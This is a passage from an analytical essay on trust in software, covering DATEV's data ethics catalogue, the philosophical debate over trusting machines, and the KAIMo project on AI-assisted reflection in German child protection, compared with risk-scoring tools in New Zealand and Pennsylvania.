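Wolf and colleagues make the catalogue part of a three-phase process. The company first identifies the people affected and sets goals based on its values. It then turns the goals into product requirements with the help of an internal data council and the data ethics group. Finally, it checks whether the product meets the requirements, using outside auditors if necessary, and starts again where the product falls short.

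This is much more specific than Koska's 2020 chapter, and it partly answers the question of who does what. But there are no figures on trust from before or after DATEV introduced the catalogue, so its effect on customers is unknown. Customers don't use the catalogue and may never hear of it. The case also links the catalogue to ability and integrity but links no measure to benevolence, the part of trust that is in doubt for the insurance customer who pays €111. A company can keep excellent records and follow all its own rules even if those rules favour the company.

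### Can people trust machines?

In *Die Verlagerung von Vertrauen vom Mensch zur Maschine*, Koska, Reder and two co-authors ask whether a machine can take the place of the person or company that people trust. The article was published in 2024 in an issue of the *Zeitschrift für Praktische Philosophie* on trust and digital technology. According to the University of Passau's summary, it starts from the usual view that trusting a technical object means considering it reliable, and that this reliability comes from people such as its manufacturer, operator or auditor. Self-learning systems complicate this view because they keep changing their selection criteria as they interact with their environment. Following Hartmann (2022), the four conclude that trust is gradually shifting from humans to machines.

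Many philosophers would object that people can rely on machines but can't trust them. If a shelf collapses, its owner may be annoyed, but she has no reason to feel betrayed by the shelf. She could feel betrayed by a carpenter who knew it was weak. The philosopher Loh applies this to cars, arguing that someone who trusts a car to work really trusts the people who built it. For Loh, who draws on Hannah Arendt, trust requires a being capable of judgement. Budnik (2024) also questions the common assumption that people can trust AI at all. He thinks the central question in the philosophical debate is how to reconcile the normative side of trust, which concerns what we may expect of others, with the epistemic side, which concerns our evidence about them.

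In an article on medicine in the same issue as Koska's, Budnik describes a dilemma. If patients can trust a medical AI, they may no longer need their relationship with a doctor. If they can't, their doctor is using something that doesn't deserve trust. The second possibility seems less worrying, because patients already accept that doctors use thermometers, which are reliable without being trustworthy in any moral sense. Rico Hauswald, also in that issue, finds both the enthusiasts and the sceptics about trust in AI unconvincing. Sonar and Herzog (2024) discuss machines that communicate in *Vertrauen (in Technik), Vertrauenswürdigkeit (von Technik), Vertrauensadjustierung (gegenüber Technik)*. A diagnostic system that reports its uncertainty could strengthen users' confidence in it.

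If Koska and his co-authors mean by a shift only a change in how people behave, their thesis could be true even if the objection is right, because people may well treat machines as if they had good intentions. The thesis needs more support if it claims that machines deserve trust. Because a system changes after it leaves the factory, its makers can't vouch for everything it does. That doesn't make the system itself trustworthy, and the better conclusion might be to trust it less.

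The measurement chapter suggests a more cautious position. It treats the company as B, the party people trust, and the software as part of X, the matter they trust it with. If the software took B's place, a customer with a complaint would have been let down by something that can't apologise, pay compensation or change its policy. Companies might find that convenient, but CDR makes sense only if the company remains the one customers trust, even when its software has learned to do things that nobody there expected.

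## The KAIMo project on AI in child protection

In KAIMo, Koska extended his work on software and trust from companies to a public authority. Customers who distrust an insurer can sometimes switch, but a family can't choose another youth welfare office (*Jugendamt*), the local authority responsible for child protection in Germany.

### The decision and the project

German constitutional law makes the upbringing of children the right and the duty of their parents. The state may step in only in cases of child endangerment (*Kindeswohlgefährdung*), and only if the parents can't or won't avert the danger. The Federal Court of Justice defines endangerment in its case law as a present danger so serious that considerable harm is foreseeable with reasonable certainty. The youth welfare office can then propose measures ranging from counselling to taking the child into care, but the courts make the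 final decision on removing a child.

In child protection, a social worker can err by leaving a child with parents who go on to injure him, or by helping to break up a family in which he would have been safe. She has to predict the future from incomplete information, often in a hurry.

German offices began 197,800 risk assessments in 2021 and confirmed the suspicion of endangerment in 30 per cent of the reported cases, according to *How can AI support social work?*, an undated bidt article about the project. Chauviré-Geib and Kadera (2023), in *Gute Kinderschutzverfahren*, give the exact figures as 59,948 confirmed cases out of 197,759 reports, which leaves about 138,000 cases in which the office looked into a family and did not find endangerment. Reports had risen by 26 per cent since 2018, while the confirmed share had stayed between 30 and 32 per cent.

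Three institutions ran KAIMo. Reder, Koska and Rebecca Gutwald worked on the philosophy in Munich. Nicholas Müller and Maximilian Kraus of the Technical University of Applied Sciences Würzburg-Schweinfurt covered the computer science, and Robert Lehmann and Jennifer Burghardt of the Nuremberg Institute of Technology covered social work. bidt lists both Koska and Gutwald as project coordinators.

*KAIMo* (2022), a project data sheet from Technische Hochschule Nürnberg, sets out four phases. The researchers would first review the literature and the software on the market, then interview staff and managers at Bavarian youth welfare offices, read case files and watch people work. Next they would build a prototype, and finally test it in the offices. Koska told bidt that many existing tools were too narrow and tended to take decisions away from people. Reder described products that recommend removing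 a child after the user enters a few characteristics.

The team first expected an algorithm to add an objective element to these decisions. It gave up this hope during the project because the information in a case file depends on what somebody noticed and how they interpreted it. *AI-assisted reflection in child welfare* (Kraus, Burghardt and Koska, 2024), a chapter in Reder and Koska's collection, describes the more modest aim of using the software to reveal blind spots in a file and inconsistencies between the people who contributed to it.

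### How the system works

The design has three components, which the chapter calls agents. They only support a social worker at different stages of a case, whereas in 2026 people mostly use the word for software that carries out long tasks by itself.

| Component | Stage | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment-Bot | assessment | gathers and sorts the information |
| Planning-Bot | planning | supports the social worker's judgement |
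| Controlling-Bot | controlling | monitors the measures the office has taken |

Suppose a teacher reports that a seven-year-old boy often comes to school hungry and has a bruise on his arm. (This case is invented, but the steps follow the chapter.)

1. **Reading the file.** The software collects call logs, professionals' notes and records of home visits, and analyses what they mean. It produces a list of features, each classified as a sign for or against endangerment. The bruise and the hunger would probably count for it. A grandmother who cooks for the boy, and a mother who accepts help, would count against it.
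2. **Drawing the case.** The system turns the list into a knowledge graph, a diagram in which points stand for people and facts and lines stand for the relations between them. The social worker might notice that everything in the file about the grandmother comes from the mother.
3. **Checking for gaps.** The software compares the file with the features found in similar cases. If those files usually include a doctor's opinion on a bruise and this one doesn't, the gap becomes visible.
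4. **Prompting reflection.** The social worker sees questions that fit the state of the case and the step she is working on. One example in the chapter is whether assumptions about the family might be influencing her assessment. The model is the Socratic method, in which a teacher uses questions to make people examine their own thinking.

The team also went through nearly 200 cognitive biases and matched them to phases of the decision. The prototype displayed a selection that fitted the context. For instance, a social worker who had suspected violence since the first phone call might get a reminder that people tend to look for evidence that confirms their suspicions.

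The chapter contains much less about the Controlling-Bot. The bot may use predictive models, but only to question whether a measure is working.

The system doesn't recommend a measure for the boy. Kraus and colleagues argue that moral judgement needs empathy, intuition and the ability to choose for or against the good, and that machines can at best imitate these. They therefore answer no to the question in the project's name, at least for the technology of the time. Koska and Reder had already used the word "assistance" in the title of their 2023 chapter on moral conflicts.

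There are also practical reasons that don't depend on any view of what machines can be. In the introduction to Reder and Koska's collection, Reder, Müller and Lehmann point out that the law requires a human to take final responsibility for such decisions. They add that no AI system in the German-speaking countries had training data that met their standards for quality and freedom from discrimination. They suggest a "very defensive" use of AI, in which the system makes no recommendations of its own. These reasons seem stronger to me than the philosophical one, since a machine without moral values could still predict which children are likely to come to harm.

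Informing and recommending are harder to separate than the chapter suggests. Labelling a bruise as a sign of endangerment is already part of the judgement. If the boy's list has nine entries on one side and two on the other, a tired social worker may read it as a score. In 2011, a German association of child protection centres similarly warned that paper questionnaires encourage mistakes when they suggest objectivity or produce a result by themselves. The chapter is also inconsistent on this point, because its plan for introducing AI in stages has the system provide "insights and recommendations".

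### Case files about invented children

The team needed many case files to train the system, but real ones contain some of the most sensitive data an authority holds. The team therefore sent short descriptions of fictitious cases to youth welfare offices across Germany and asked social workers to write them up as they would real cases. Koska told bidt that the researchers combined these synthetic files with real, anonymised ones.

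Koska also hoped to use synthetic files against bias, but he put this as a question and reported no result. Such files could help with the overrepresentation of some groups in the records of German youth welfare offices, because researchers who invent the cases can decide how often each group appears. But the people who write up the invented cases belong to the same profession as those who wrote the real files, so they may bring the same prejudices. Koska recognized this problem when he said that a professional may already have put an implicit decision into the file.

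A better use might be to detect bias. Researchers could send out the boy's case in two versions that differ only in the family's surname, and compare the write-ups. This is impossible with real files because no two families are alike. KAIMo does not appear to have made this comparison.

Another limit of invented cases is that they have no outcomes. Nobody can find out whether the boy came to harm, so a system can learn from his file how social workers write, but not which children are in danger. This matters less for KAIMo than it would for a system that predicts risk.

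### Risk scores in New Zealand and the United States

In New Zealand, researchers developed a model that linked data from welfare, child protection, health and education services to calculate a risk score for each child. Scores of 9 and 10 suggested intensive intervention, which would have affected 5 per cent of the population, according to Schlögl-Flierl and Ziethmann's *Addressing the needs and demands of child welfare*. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, from a county in Pennsylvania, also combines several sources of data into a score, and a high score counts as a sign of greater danger.

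The main objection is that such scores track poverty. The New Zealand model associated abuse with single parenthood, time on benefits and earlier contact with child protection services, and the authorities abandoned it before it was used. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks criticized the Allegheny tool on similar grounds in 2018. Reder, Müller and Lehmann say that treating poverty as a cause of endangerment confuses correlation with causation. That is true, but a score can predict well without identifying causes. The more serious problem is that poor families deal with public authorities more often, which gives officials more opportunities to notice and record possible problems, so a model trained on those records may partly predict who gets reported.

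Selective records can also distort estimates of risk. *Blick in die algorithmische Kristallkugel* (2023), an article from the German youth protection body AJS NRW, describes a model in Illinois whose data included only files of proven abuse. In the article, the computer scientist Florian Gallwitz says that such data lead to the chance of severe abuse and death being systematically overestimated.

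A score's usefulness also depends on which families it covers. A hypothetical score might flag 80 per cent of endangered children and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 reported children, 300 of them endangered, it would flag 240 correctly and 70 wrongly, so 77 per cent of its warnings would be right. Among 1,000 children from the general population, 10 of them endangered, it would flag 8 correctly and 99 wrongly, so only 7 per cent would be right. The same score could therefore be useful to a German office that already has a report, but do great damage if used to search the whole population.

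When information is missing, KAIMo shows the gap to the social worker, who can ask about it. A scoring model, by contrast, usually needs a value for every variable, so its developers have to fill gaps with estimates, which can distort the result.

### What KAIMo gives up

The strongest argument for scores is that statistical instruments often predict better than people do. Reder, Müller and Lehmann acknowledge that in many good meta-studies, which pool the results of earlier research, these instruments were clearly more accurate than professionals who relied on intuition and discussion. They find it remarkable that many German specialists still prefer individual expertise, and attribute this partly to a fear that standard procedures will devalue the profession.

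Experienced social workers judge a new case by what happened in earlier ones, as the instruments do, so the critics' objection that statistics about groups can't be applied to an individual child is weak. Social workers' judgement also isn't reliable enough for them to do without help. Macsenaere (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Kinder- und Jugendhilfe*, cites studies in which youth welfare staff chose the best form of support in over 60 per cent of cases but an unsuitable one in about 25 per cent.

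KAIMo gives up well-supported gains in prediction for better reflection, a benefit that still needs evidence. That may be the right choice where the data are badly biased. But a social worker's wrong prediction harms a child as much as a computer's, and the project's case would be stronger if it compared the two kinds of error.

An office could combine the social worker's judgment with a statistical estimate by having her record her own assessment before it shows her the estimate and the facts behind it. An estimate that the boy is probably in danger still doesn't settle whether he needs a foster family or his mother needs help at home.

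### Acceptance and automation bias

Koska told bidt that people accept AI systems more readily in everyday work the more human-like the systems are. Social workers had said it would help if the machine could talk to them, and they also liked having passages highlighted in case files. His remark reads as a general rule, but the bidt article includes no measurements to support it.

In 2023 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, warned of automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's assessment without checking it. As quoted in the introduction to Reder and Koska's collection, the council called for technical and organisational safeguards that make it harder for professionals to follow machines unchecked. The introduction adds that people may follow a machine even when they don't fully agree with it. A friendly voice could make this worse.

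Acceptance is therefore a poor final aim. Some acceptance is necessary, because a system can't help anyone if nobody uses it, and social workers have long been sceptical of digital technology. But the office needs people who use the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and acceptance can be high even if they never overrule it. In their chapter, Koska and Wolf also reject acceptance as a measure of trust.

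The project addresses this danger by replacing recommendations with questions. This reduces it, since a social worker can't simply obey a question about her own assumptions, but doesn't remove it. If the completeness check finds no gaps in the boy's file, she may stop looking, even though the software only compared it with other files that may have the same gap. Questions can also steer people, especially when they always concern the same side of the case.

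Personal liability adds to the pressure. Kraus and colleagues note that social workers often have to answer for their decisions as private individuals. A social worker who wrongly dismisses a prompt about the bruise may have to explain the record of it in court, so it is safer for her to act on every warning, even if she disagrees with it.

The Ethics Council also wanted such systems to improve decisions, not to save on staff or raise efficiency. KAIMo started from the assumption that digital tools could make casework faster and more transparent. These aims can conflict, because a social worker who takes the questions seriously needs more time for each case. An office that bought the system to save time would have a reason to let her dismiss them.

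### Testing and later projects

Youth welfare staff were to test the prototype in the project's last phase. Kraus and colleagues mention an evaluation in which users saw the selected biases, but don't say how many people took part, whether they worked on real cases or what the results were. Technische Hochschule Nürnberg's *KAIMo* (2024) lists the project as complete without giving results.

In 2025, Lehmann and Burghardt published a study of whether professionals accept KAIMo, in a section of about two pages in their chapter of Macsenaere's book. The study does not show whether professionals make better decisions with the system. It is unclear whether the project ever tested that, or whether any office used the prototype in its daily work.

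The synthetic files would suit such a test well. To measure the system's benefit, researchers could remove an important fact from an invented case, give the case to social workers with and without the system, and count how many notice the gap. To measure automation bias, they could deliberately make the software miss the gap and see how many people still find it.

Kraus and colleagues expected large language models to find signs of risk in case files and to recognise when those signs contradict each other. Models now need much less special training for such work than they did in 2023, so a project starting now could probably reserve most of its synthetic files for testing.

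In 2025, Macsenaere wrote that German youth welfare services still hardly used AI, though he expected the first prototypes to reach them soon. Several other projects have since taken up similar questions, but it is unclear whether any builds on KAIMo. BFH's *AI in Children and Families Services*, a Swiss-led project planned to run from April 2025 to May 2026, introduced existing AI tools to services in Baden-Württemberg. FAU's *AI Agents and Social Services* (2026) announced a workshop on KIDaS, a German project about agents that might look for support services, prepare counselling sessions and coordinate between agencies. Those agents would do much more on their own than KAIMo's three bots.

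The closest parallel to KAIMo is in Zurich, where ZHAW, a university of applied sciences, is working with the canton's youth office on decision support for child protection. The project plans to test three prototypes with experts. The simplest shows a probability, and the most elaborate combines a language model's report with a knowledge graph. Unlike KAIMo, the Zurich project would let professionals compare a risk estimate with a fuller picture of the case.
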